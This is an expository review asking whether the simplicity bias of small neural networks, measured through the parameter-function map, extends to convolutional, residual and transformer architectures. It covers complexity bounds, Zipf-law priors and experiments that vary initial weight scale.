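# Does the bias of small neural networks toward simple functions carry over to larger architectures and other tasks?

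## The parameter-function map and the three claims that must hold at scale

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives the right answers on a set of examples. The network is useful if it also gives right answers on new examples, which researchers call generalisation. Modern networks usually have many more weights than training examples, and vast numbers of weight settings fit a typical training set perfectly but still get new examples wrong. Simplicity bias is one explanation of why training rarely ends at such a setting. On this account, most settings compute simple functions, so a search among them tends to land on a simple one, and simple functions tend to be right. Researchers first measured the bias in a fully connected network with seven binary inputs. Language models have billions of weights and do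 a different kind of task, and the evidence that the explanation carries over to them is uneven.

### Networks that can fit random labels

The puzzle took its present form from an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and kept every training setting the same. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training a network in small steps on batches of data, still fitted the training set perfectly. The error on new images was about 90 per cent, the same as random guessing. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted their training data but did well on new images.

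Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this is awkward for classical learning theory. That theory guarantees a small gap between training error and test error when the learner can reach only a limited class of functions. If these networks were limited in that way, their training error on random labels would have to be high, because random labels force the test error to be high. But the training error was close to zero, so the class is not limited, the guarantee does not apply, and the good results on true labels need some other explanation.

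Something must determine which of the functions that fit the training data a network learns. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) say that the architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data must combine to produce this result. Simplicity bias is a proposal about how they combine, and stating it exactly takes a few definitions.

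### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, introduced the central concept, the parameter-function map. This is the rule M that takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function f that the network computes. In these experiments, a "function" is one particular labelling of a fixed, finite list of inputs. Two networks compute the same function if they label every input on the list alike, even if their weights are quite different.

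Three probability distributions follow, here in the form that Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, gave them. The prior over functions is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

Here P_par is the distribution of the random weights, usually independent Gaussians, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. So P(f) is the probability that weights drawn from P_par produce f.

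The Bayesian posterior is what remains after someone draws weights at random and keeps only the networks that fit the training set S:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit. Among those functions the posterior preserves the ratios of the prior exactly.

The optimiser distribution is the probability that training from a random start θ₀ ends at weights θ₁ that compute f:

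P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ₁) = f] P_SGD(θ₁|θ₀, S) P_par(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ₁

Nothing in the definitions makes the posterior and the optimiser distribution equal.

A single unit with two weights, small enough to work through by hand, outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input is 0 or 1, and the weights are independent standard Gaussians. On the input (0,0) the sum is zero, so the output is 0. On (0,1) the output depends on the sign of w₂, on (1,0) on the sign of w₁, and on (1,1) on the sign of w₁ + w₂. When the weights have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines the output on (1,1), and by symmetry each weight has probability 1/2 of being the larger.

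| Weights | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | x₁ OR x₂ | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 1 | x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | x₁ AND NOT x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₂ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 1 | x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₁ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 0 | x₂ AND NOT x₁ | 1/8 |

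The unit can compute six of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs. It cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, because that would require two positive weights whose sum is not positive.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a unit of this type with n inputs, the number of input combinations labelled 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, with probability 2⁻ⁿ each. The table agrees, since functions with zero, one, two and three 1s each have a total probability of 1/4. Only one function has no 1s, while very many have roughly half 1s, so each lopsided function gets far more probability than a balanced one as n grows. The prior is already uneven at n = 2, but this is weak evidence of a bias toward simplicity, because copying x₁ is hardly more complicated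 than OR and has half the probability.

If we now add one training example, with input (1,0) and label 1, three functions fit it. Their posterior probabilities are 1/2 for OR, 1/4 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₁ AND NOT x₂. Gradient descent on that example changes only w₁, because x₂ = 0 removes w₂ from the sum. Half the runs start with w₁ positive and need no training. In the other half, w₁ starts negative and increases. If training stops as soon as the example is classified correctly, w₁ ends barely above zero, too small to outweigh a negative w₂. The optimiser distribution is then 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8, in the same order. If training continues and w₁ keeps growing, probability shifts from x₁ AND NOT x₂ to x₁, so the outcome depends on the details of training as well as on the prior.

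### Measuring simplicity

The standard theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The first million digits of π appear to have no pattern, but their complexity is low because a short program can print them. The choice of programming language changes the value by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This constant is negligible for long strings but may matter for short ones. A more serious limitation is that no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so every experiment uses a substitute measure.

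Lempel-Ziv complexity is the usual proxy for the complexity of a function of binary inputs. The function's outputs are written as a string of n bits, and a compression algorithm cuts the string into words, starting a new word whenever it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. The measure is log₂(n) times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. If all the bits are equal, it is log₂(n). A string of 128 zeros scores 7, the alternating string 0101… of the same length takes three words and scores 21, and a typical random string scores well over 100. The measure would rate the binary digits of π as complex, even though a short program can generate them, and its value depends on the order in which the inputs are listed.

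### What the complexity bound does and does not establish

The theoretical case for simplicity bias rests on a result about maps in general. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, considered any rule that turns inputs into outputs, from RNA folding to a model of financial trading, and asked how often a random input produces a given output x. Their answer is an upper bound:

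P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

K(x) is a computable estimate of the complexity of x. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the map but not on x. For a neural network, the map's input is the weights and its output is the function the network computes.

Given the map and the size of its input set, a short program can run through all the inputs and list every output with its probability. A standard code can then describe any output x in about −log₂ P(x) bits, using the shortest codewords for the most common outputs. An output produced by one in a thousand inputs therefore has a description of about ten bits. Its complexity, given the map, cannot be much greater than that, so an output of high complexity must have low probability.

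Getting from this argument to the usable formula takes five conditions:

- The map must itself be simple, with a description much shorter than that of a typical output. Otherwise the map could contain the complexity.
- There must be many more inputs than outputs.
- The number of outputs must be large.
- The map must be nonlinear.
- It must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but look complex to a compression algorithm.

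Valle Pérez and colleagues checked these conditions for networks. A short program can load a list of weights into an architecture and evaluate it on every possible input. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of binary inputs, while a typical function of those inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to write down. The group regards the last condition as the least understood. As Mingard and colleagues noted in 2019, the rigorous result covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large. The version that uses a computable estimate is a conjecture that has worked well in tests.

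The bound describes the form a bias takes if a map is biased and meets the conditions. It does not prove that the map is biased, because a map that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy it. Dingle and colleagues also built a map that breaks the first condition, using a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1 and −1 entries followed by a threshold. More than half of the inputs map to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, so the map is strongly biased, but the probability of an output is unrelated to its complexity.

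The bound is also only an upper limit on probability, so an output can be both simple and rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* links such outputs to unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, which limits the total probability of these outputs.

How steeply probability falls with complexity matters as much as whether it falls. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions outnumber simple ones. If the probability of a single function falls as 2^(−*a*K) with *a* = 1, the two effects cancel and no level of complexity dominates. If *a* is below 1, each complex function is less likely than each simple one, but a random network will still usually compute a complex one. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found that a larger variance of the initial weights can push *a* below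 1, and that the network then generalises poorly. A downward slope in a larger network therefore does not by itself show that the bias is strong enough to explain generalisation.

### Three claims

The explanation needs three things to be true of the networks and tasks in question:

1. Untrained networks favour simple functions.
2. Training follows that preference.
3. Simple functions suit the task.

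Louis (2024), whose Oxford group made the first measurements, works with two hypotheses. The first combines the claim that the map is biased with the claim that such a bias helps generalisation. These claims are better kept separate because they rest on different evidence. The bias is a property of an architecture, while whether it helps generalisation depends on the world, or at least on the dataset.

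The claim about untrained networks has to be checked for each architecture, since each has its own parameter-function map. In a fully connected network, every unit passes its output to every unit in the next layer. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state from each item to the next. A transformer, the architecture of today's language models, updates each position in a sequence with a weighted average over other positions, and computes the weights from the sequence itself. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected the bias to extend to larger networks because the argument behind the bound is general. That is a reason to look for the bias, but the bound doesn't establish whether it exists or how strong it is.

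In symbols, the claim about training is that P_SGD(f|S) is close to P_B(f|S). The intuition is that if the region of weight space belonging to one function is many orders of magnitude larger than the region belonging to another, almost any search will hit the larger one first. Supporters also point out that gradient descent without random batches generalises to within a few percentage points of SGD. That rules out batch noise, but not gradient-following itself, as the main cause of generalisation. In the two-weight example, following the gradient was enough to make the two distributions differ. If P_SGD and P_B differ greatly in large networks, measurements on untrained networks lose most of their relevance, even if they show a clear bias.

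The claim about the task has the least theory behind it. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that "simplicity" means one thing in the classical theorems and another in newer explanations of generalisation. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of functions, meaning how few patterns of labels the class can fit. A small class has the same guarantee even if every function in it is complicated. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties this to generalisation in a comparable way. The simplicity of an individual function also depends on the language used to describe it, since a change of encoding can make a long description short. The closest results are bounds for networks that compress well, but these are tight only when functions that compress well also fit the data, which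 is the assumption at issue.

The Oxford researchers do not really dispute this. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a bias towards simplicity does not by itself imply good generalisation, and that the data must be of a kind that simple functions describe. There is independent evidence that some datasets are of this kind. The images of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, have 784 pixels each, but one estimate puts their effective number of dimensions at about 15. The philosophical objection therefore weakens the claim that simplicity is a general law of learning, but it does much less to weaken the testable claim that simple functions describe a given dataset. That claim is most clearly false for random labels, where the bias does not help.

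### Why nobody can simply count

Claims about P(f) can be tested directly by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each labelling results. The obstacle is the number of possible labellings, which is 2^m for m inputs with two possible labels. Ten inputs give 1,024, which is manageable, but the 100 test images that Mingard and colleagues used in most of their 2020 experiments give about 1.3 × 10^30. With ten classes and 1,000 images, the number is 10^1000. A labelling of probability p turns up about once in every 1/p draws, so a sample of a hundred million networks provides almost no information about functions rarer than one in a hundred million. Sampling does find the few most probable functions if the bias is strong enough for a few to dominate, but the claim compares those functions with the rest, which never appear in the sample.

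The posterior is even harder to estimate, because it requires sampling random networks until some happen to fit the whole training set. A language model also outputs a probability for each of many thousands of possible next words or word fragments, rather than a label, so it has a "function" in the narrow sense only after someone decides how to round those probabilities.

One way to avoid the counting is to use the Gaussian process limit. Each output of a network is a sum of contributions from the units in the layer below. As the layers become infinitely wide, with independent random weights, the outputs on any finite list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. For outputs y = (y₁, …, y_m) the density is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y), where K is now a matrix (not the complexity) whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of the outputs on inputs i and j. The matrix depends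 on the architecture and the variance of the weights, and one can calculate it without sampling any networks. The probability of a labelling is the probability that every yᵢ has the right sign, which has good numerical approximations. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the limit with ten million random networks of ordinary width, on ten MNIST images, and found very close agreement. The drawback is that training in this limit changes only the last layer, as Mingard explains in his thesis, whereas training also changes the hidden layers of practical networks.

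Every study of large networks uses this approximation or another proxy. Instead of probabilities, many measure a property of the networks they sample, such as sensitivity, which is how often the output changes when one input bit flips. Photographs have no natural order, so a string of their labels has no well-defined Lempel-Ziv complexity. Work on images often uses the critical sample ratio instead, which is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. This ratio measures smoothness near the data, but a smooth function does not necessarily have a short program. Valle Pérez and colleagues computed several such measures on small networks and found that they were correlated but not identical.

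## A seven-input network whose random weights favour simple functions

The first direct measurements of P(f) needed a network small enough for random draws to produce the same function many times. Valle Pérez and colleagues used one with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and a single binary output. The units were ReLUs, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. They checked that the network could express almost all of these functions, then drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

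### Probability and rank

When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies closely followed one formula, in which r is the rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

This is a version of Zipf's law, best known from word counts, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. The constant ln 2^128, about 88.7, makes the probabilities add up to roughly 1, so the formula has no parameter fitted to the data. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. Switching between Gaussian and uniform distributions for the weights, or changing the variance, made very little difference to the curve.

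The same formula gives the last-ranked function a probability of about 3 × 10^−41. The first-ranked function is 2^128 times as probable, hence the estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. The experiment measured only about eight of those orders, because a function had to appear at least once in 10^10 draws to be counted. If the formula holds, the counts cover roughly the first hundred million ranks, which together have only about a fifth of the total probability. The other four-fifths of random networks compute functions so rare that a sample of this size would hardly ever produce the same one twice. For those functions, the law is an extrapolation across some thirty orders of magnitude.

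### The frequent functions are simple ones

A function's probability rank doesn't measure its simplicity, so the researchers also plotted probability against Lempel-Ziv complexity, using 10^8 draws. Every high-probability function had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell exponentially with complexity, as the bound of Dingle and colleagues predicts. They left out functions that came up only once, because a single hit in N draws gives an estimate of 1/N however rare the function is, which makes the rarest functions look more common than they are. The pattern also held when they measured complexity by the number of operations in a short Boolean expression for the function, or by how often its output changes between neighbouring inputs.

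Next they trained the network on target functions of varying complexity. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training examples even after many thousands of steps, so they used a variant they call adversarial SGD, which picks examples more often the worse the network has recently done on them. Error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target. The network did no better than guessing on truly random targets, and sometimes did worse.

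The network's bias toward simple functions is partly, but not entirely, a bias toward lopsided ones, those with mostly 0s or mostly 1s, which also tend to have low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked this with targets that had equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and a slightly smaller network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The error still varied a good deal between targets and rose with their complexity.

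### Why a bias toward each simple function may not be enough

The measurements show that a given simple function is more likely than a given complex one. Complex functions are far more numerous, however, so whether a random network will probably compute a simple function depends on the slope *a* in the complexity bound. People often take the measurements alone to mean that it will.

With about 2^K functions at complexity K, each of probability about 2^(−*a*K), their combined probability P(K) is proportional to 2^((1−*a*)K). Comparing K = 10 with K = 100 gives:

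| *a* | One function at K = 10, relative to one at K = 100 | All functions at K = 100, relative to all at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^90 times as likely | equally likely |
| 0.9 | 2^81 times as likely | 2^9 (512) times as likely |
| 0.5 | 2^45 times as likely | 2^45 times as likely |
| 0 | equally likely | 2^90 times as likely |

The row for *a* = 0.5 illustrates the objection. Each function of complexity 10 is 35 trillion times more likely than each function of complexity 100, yet a random network is 35 trillion times more likely to compute a function of complexity 100 than one of complexity 10.

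The Zipf formula corresponds to *a* = 1. Under it, the functions between rank r and rank 2r have a total probability of ln 2 / ln 2^128, which is 1/128 for any r. If simpler functions come first, those of complexity K have ranks around 2^K, so each extra bit of complexity adds functions with the same total probability. About half of random networks therefore compute functions from the upper half of the complexity range, and the objection holds against the claim that most settings of the weights compute simple functions.

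That objection does not defeat the explanation of generalisation, which only requires simple functions to outweigh complex ones among the functions that fit the training data. Suppose the target has complexity 30 and the training set contains 64 of the 128 inputs. A very complex function has labels that look like coin flips, so it fits all 64 examples with probability 2^−64. There are about 2^128 such functions, so about 2^64 of them fit by chance. If *a* = 1, each has a relative weight of 2^−128, and their combined weight is 2^−64, far less than the target's 2^−30. If *a* = 0.5, their combined weight is 2^64 × 2^−64 = 1, about 33,000 times the target's 2^−15. A learner that picks functions in proportion to these weights would therefore generalise when *a* = 1 but would be guessing when *a* = 0.5.

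Lempel-Ziv complexity is not a true count of bits. It reaches about 179 for 128-bit strings, although writing down such a string never takes many more than 128 bits. A slope fitted on the Lempel-Ziv scale is therefore not exactly the *a* of the table. It is safer to check whether P(K) is flat or rises exponentially, since a modest stretch of the scale cannot turn one into the other.

### Weakening the bias with larger initial weights

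A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation in one kind of network leaves room for some other property of the network to be the real cause. It would be better to change the bias and see whether generalisation changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 journal version of their earlier preprint, found a way to do this. They kept the seven inputs but used ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units, which squash their weighted sum into the range from −1 to 1. The quantity they varied was σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights. (The standard deviation of each weight is σ_w divided by the square root of the layer's width.)

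When σ_w is small, in what physicists call the ordered regime, every layer shrinks the difference between any two inputs, and after many layers all inputs produce nearly the same output. When σ_w is large, in the chaotic regime, each layer amplifies small differences, and two inputs that differ in a single bit produce unrelated outputs. In very deep tanh networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's weighted sum), the border between the regimes is at σ_w = 1. With only ten layers, the change is gradual. According to the researchers' replies in the *Peer Review File*, P(K) stays roughly flat below σ_w = 1 and first departs noticeably from that shape at about 1.5.

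In *Supplementary Information*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues solve the extreme of the chaotic regime exactly by taking the Gaussian process limit and letting both the depth and σ_w go to infinity. The covariance between the outputs on any two different inputs then goes to zero, so the output on each input is an independent coin flip and every labelling of m inputs has a probability of 2^−m. Such a network is not biased toward any function, even though its parameter-function map is still simple.

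Between the extremes, Mingard and colleagues sampled 10^8 networks at each of several values of σ_w. At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat, close to the *a* = 1 case. At σ_w = 8, it rose steeply toward complex functions, as expected for *a* below 1. Yet the σ_w = 8 network still strongly favoured individual simple functions. The researchers estimated that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This advantage did not outweigh the far greater number of complex functions, so the objection applies to a real network and is not just a logical possibility.

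The figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation. At σ_w = 8 no function appeared twice in the sample, so the researchers extended the measured P(K) down to low complexity along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then divided by an estimate of the number of functions at each level. Results from smaller systems give some support for this. With five inputs there are about 4.3 billion functions, and 10^8 draws at σ_w = 8 were enough to include even the constant functions. P(K) grew exponentially in that system, as the extrapolation assumes. With four inputs there are only 65,536 functions, few enough to measure nearly the whole prior, and the same contrast between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 appeared.

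### What the weaker bias does to trained networks

The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopped when the training error reached zero, and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set. A learner that picks one of them uniformly at random gets half the test inputs wrong on average, whatever the target function is.

On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 network did far better than the σ_w = 8 network. Over 1,000 runs per target, the function that the σ_w = 1 network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network usually found functions more complex than the target. The gap in performance narrowed as targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. This pattern is expected if the bias is the cause, since a preference for simple functions does not help when the target is complex.

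In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks on 100 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit above the target function's complexity, the uniform random learner's error rose steadily because more wrong functions became available. The σ_w = 1 network's error barely changed. In 10,000 runs, that network never found a solution with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, so raising the limit allowed functions it would not have found anyway. The σ_w = 8 network found only solutions with a complexity of about 70 or more.

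They also tried to predict where training would end without running it. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For a function with 10 per cent errors and 64 examples, that is about 1 in 850. For each level of complexity they averaged this quantity over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied it by P(K) from the untrained networks:

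P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩

The first factor depends only on the architecture and initial weights, and the second only on the data. The predicted distributions resembled those that training produced, for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes. Mingard and colleagues measured the differences between distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 2.26 between the two kinds of trained network, but only 0.27 and 0.28 between each kind and its prediction. The predicted and observed means still differed significantly in nearly every case. The formula captures the main behaviour but is not exact, a respectable result for a method that reduces each level of complexity to five functions.

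Larger initial weights may change training as well as the prior, which makes it harder to read these results as cause and effect. ReLU networks provide a control, because their prior hardly depends on σ_w. With cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in classification, ReLU networks continued to generalise well as σ_w grew, which supports the idea that the prior is responsible for the effect in tanh networks. With squared-error loss, they generalised worse at large σ_w even though the prior had barely changed. Initial weights can therefore also affect generalisation without changing the prior, and the clearest evidence for the prior's role comes from the cross-entropy runs.

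### What researchers have proved

Sampling and curve-fitting support most of the claims so far. A few results about small or idealised networks are theorems.

In 2019, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a single unit without a bias term is equally likely to produce any number of 1s. They also proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, the preference for lopsided functions, whose outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s, grows stronger with every added layer. Lopsided functions are simple because listing their few exceptions describes them completely. But the theorem does not cover simple functions that are not lopsided, such as the alternating string 0101…, which has as many 1s as 0s. Sampling partly fills this gap, since the alternating function came up much more often than the average function with equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

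In his thesis, Mingard analyses a simplified model, a discrete fully connected network. He proves a one-to-one correspondence between these networks and logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, meaning an OR of several ANDs. For example, XOR in this form is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁). He measures a function's complexity by the length of its shortest such formula, which, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, is computable. This length also corresponds to the smallest total size of weights with which the network can express the function. He shows that the network's prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas, and that functions that need long ones are not learnable in practice. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, penalises formula length in this model and strengthens the preference for short formulas.

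In these results, "simple" has a precise meaning, but a narrower one than having a short program. A one-line program can compute the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. But parity's shortest formula of this kind on seven inputs needs 64 clauses, each with all seven variables. Flipping any input changes the output, so no two clauses can merge. Among the ordinary tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues, the one with σ_w = 1 did worse than guessing on five-input parity when trained on 16 examples, but it learned seven-input parity from 100 examples.

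Another exception in the five-input network is more awkward, because the function is simple on any reasonable measure. It outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal, so its output string is 1001 repeated eight times. It never came up in 10^8 random draws, and the network generalised poorly on it. Neither problem occurred with 0011 repeated eight times, the string for a function that copies one input bit. The complexity bound allows such exceptions, so a low Lempel-Ziv score does not guarantee that a network will find a function easily.

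### Does the size of the network matter?

In the original paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the network's size should hardly matter, as long as it is big enough to express every function on the list of inputs. First, the Zipf formula depends only on the number of possible functions. Extra weights do not change that number, so they should not change the curve. Second, the complexity bound depends on the function's complexity, and the network affects only the constants *a* and *b*.

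Only the upper bound has been proved, and only for true Kolmogorov complexity. There is no proof that the bias carries over to larger networks. Zipf's law is an empirical fit to the most frequent functions of one small network, and a larger network could follow the same curve with different functions at the top of the ranking. The bound also allows *a* and *b* to differ between architectures, and the later tanh experiments show that *a* can change within a single architecture when only the scale of the weights changes.

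Depth affected the bias even in the original experiments. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, most likely because the network could express more of them. Going from two to eight shifted the distribution back toward simple functions. In tanh networks with σ_w above the threshold, added layers make the network more chaotic and weaken the bias. Adding layers can therefore strengthen or weaken the bias, depending on the activation function and initial weights.

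The evidence on width is more favourable to the argument. Mingard and colleagues compared trained ten-layer networks of width 64 with an approximation to the Gaussian process limit. They made the approximation by training only the last layer of a network of width 16,384. The distributions over complexity were much the same. They conclude that network size "is not an important factor" in whether networks generalise at all, though it may matter for how well they generalise. The comparison supports this conclusion for width and for functions of seven bits.

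One referee was not persuaded that any of this applies to real networks. In the *Peer Review File*, the referee calls the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and suggests that the title should have mentioned it. The researchers reply that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from the Ising model, a grid of interacting two-way switches that leaves out nearly everything about real materials. They argue that the puzzle of generalisation is fully present in their network, because it can overfit and usually does not. That is a fair defence of studying the puzzle in a small network, but it leaves open whether the solution is the same elsewhere, since a larger network with richer inputs could generalise for additional reasons.

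A larger test used 128 binary inputs, ten hidden layers of width 256 and up to 16,384 training examples. When the target simply copied the first input bit, the networks with σ_w = 1 or 2 learned it, and those with larger σ_w began to learn it when they had enough data. As the targets became more complex, the networks could no longer learn them from the available data. The seven-input networks showed the same pattern. The larger test shows how generalisation depends on the target and the initial weights, but it doesn't measure P(f), because with 2^128 possible inputs a function's full output table is too large to write down, and so nobody can count how often each function occurs.

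The study's experiments closest to ordinary practice used fully connected tanh networks of width 200 on images. Mingard and colleagues trained them on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and test error rose with both σ_w and depth. They also drew 20,000 random networks and measured the critical sample ratio of their labels on 1,000 digits. Networks with σ_w = 2 produced complex labellings much more often than networks with σ_w = 1. When they replaced a quarter or a half of the training labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had with seven inputs. They could not calculate how many functions of each complexity fit the image data, so they could not repeat the prediction that had worked on the small network, and their argument for images depends on the resemblance between the two sets of plots.

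## Convolutional and residual networks on images

In the paper that reported the seven-input experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. Here a function is one way of labelling all 1,000 images. Each image has two possible labels, so there are 2^1000 functions, or about 10^301. The group drew 250 random settings of the weights and calculated the probability of each resulting labelling from the Gaussian process limit.

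They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which here is the share of the images that have another input within a fixed distance r that the same network labels differently. The ratio is 0 if no change within that distance alters any image's label, and 1 if every image lies within that distance of a boundary between labels.

Across the 250 networks, probability and the critical sample ratio were strongly correlated, with the more probable labellings coming from networks with lower ratios. This was the first evidence, though fairly weak, that the bias exists in networks beyond toy size. The ratio depends on what the network does between the images, so two networks that label all 1,000 images alike can have different ratios. A network that gives nearly every image the same label will also have a low ratio, so the plot does not distinguish a bias toward simple labellings from a bias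 toward lopsided ones. The probabilities are also rough, because two standard ways of approximating them on samples of 1,000 inputs gave logarithms that differed by up to about 10 per cent. If the natural logarithm is −300, a 10 per cent difference changes the probability by a factor of e^30, or about 10^13. The plot can therefore show a broad trend, but not a reliable probability for any one labelling.

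### The 1/rank law in many architectures

With fewer images, counting is possible again. In 2023, Ridout and Nemenman reported in *Zipf's criticality in learning systems* that many learning machines, not only deep networks, produce each function with a probability proportional to 1/rank, where functions are ranked from most to least probable. With Mingard, Louis and others, they then tested this law on a wide range of architectures. For each system, they drew 10^8 random settings of the weights and counted how often each labelling of 20 or 100 inputs appeared, with two possible labels per input.

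The systems included a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, and a convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. A residual network is a type of convolutional network in which shortcuts add each block's input to its output. A graph network, which passes information between linked items, classified scientific papers. In every case, the probabilities followed the 1/rank law, except for the few most frequent labellings. The same was true of a transformer, although the main experiment kept the pretrained weights of a language model, RoBERTa, and randomised only the last layer. A supplementary run with all the weights randomised gave a similar result.

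For 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 labellings, few enough for the sample to cover them all, and the law held until the probabilities dropped off at the highest ranks. For 100 inputs, the sample reached only a tiny fraction of the labellings. The team argues that the law continues beyond that fraction, based on the height of the curve as well as its slope. All the probabilities add up to 1, so the height of the measured part depends on how much probability the unmeasured part contains. If probability fell as 1/rank^1.1 instead of 1/rank, the curve for 100 inputs would be about seven times as high, and the data would clearly rule that out. This check is better than extending a line, but it constrains only the total probability of the unseen labellings, not the shape of the curve there.

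No full paper on these experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026, though the team had planned to submit one in late 2025.

### Why the law is weak evidence of simplicity

A prior can follow the 1/rank law even if it doesn't depend on what the images contain. In the Gaussian process limit, the prior depends only on the covariances between a network's outputs on different images. In very deep networks, the correlation between outputs approaches the same value ρ for every pair of images, however similar the images are. If the correlations are exactly equal, each output is the sum of two Gaussian parts, one shared by all the images and one specific to each image.

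At ρ = 1/2 the two parts have equal variance, and the probabilities are easy to work out. Let z be the shared part, scaled to have a variance of 1. Each image gets the label 1 with probability Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Because z is itself a standard Gaussian variable, Φ(z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The number of 1s among m images is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to m. A particular labelling with k 1s has the probability

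P = 1 / [(m + 1) × C(m, k)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of m. For 20 images this gives:

| Images with the rarer label | Number of such labellings | Probability of each | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.8% | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.24% | 3 to 42 |
| 2 | 380 | 0.025% | 43 to 422 |
| 5 | 31,008 | 3.1 × 10^−6 | 12,393 to 43,400 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 2.6 × 10^−7 | 863,821 to 1,048,576 |

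The probabilities fall in steps that roughly follow 1/rank, and the fitted exponent gets closer to 1 as the number of images grows. But a Bayesian learner with this prior can't learn to recognise images, because its predictions don't depend on what a new image shows. If s of the m training images have the label 1, it gives every new image the label 1 with probability (s + 1)/(m + 2). When the two classes are equally common, it is wrong half the time.

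The shared part z is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many observations at once. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, showed that such variables produce the 1/rank law under very mild conditions. A mixture of many models can follow the law even if none of them does so alone. They identified latent variables of this kind behind the law in language, recordings of neurons and amino acid sequences. It is therefore not very surprising to find the law in a network, and no bias toward short programs is needed to explain it. The ideal prior of algorithmic information theory, which weights each object by its Kolmogorov complexity, also follows the law, at least asymptotically, so the rank plot looks much the same for excellent and worthless priors.

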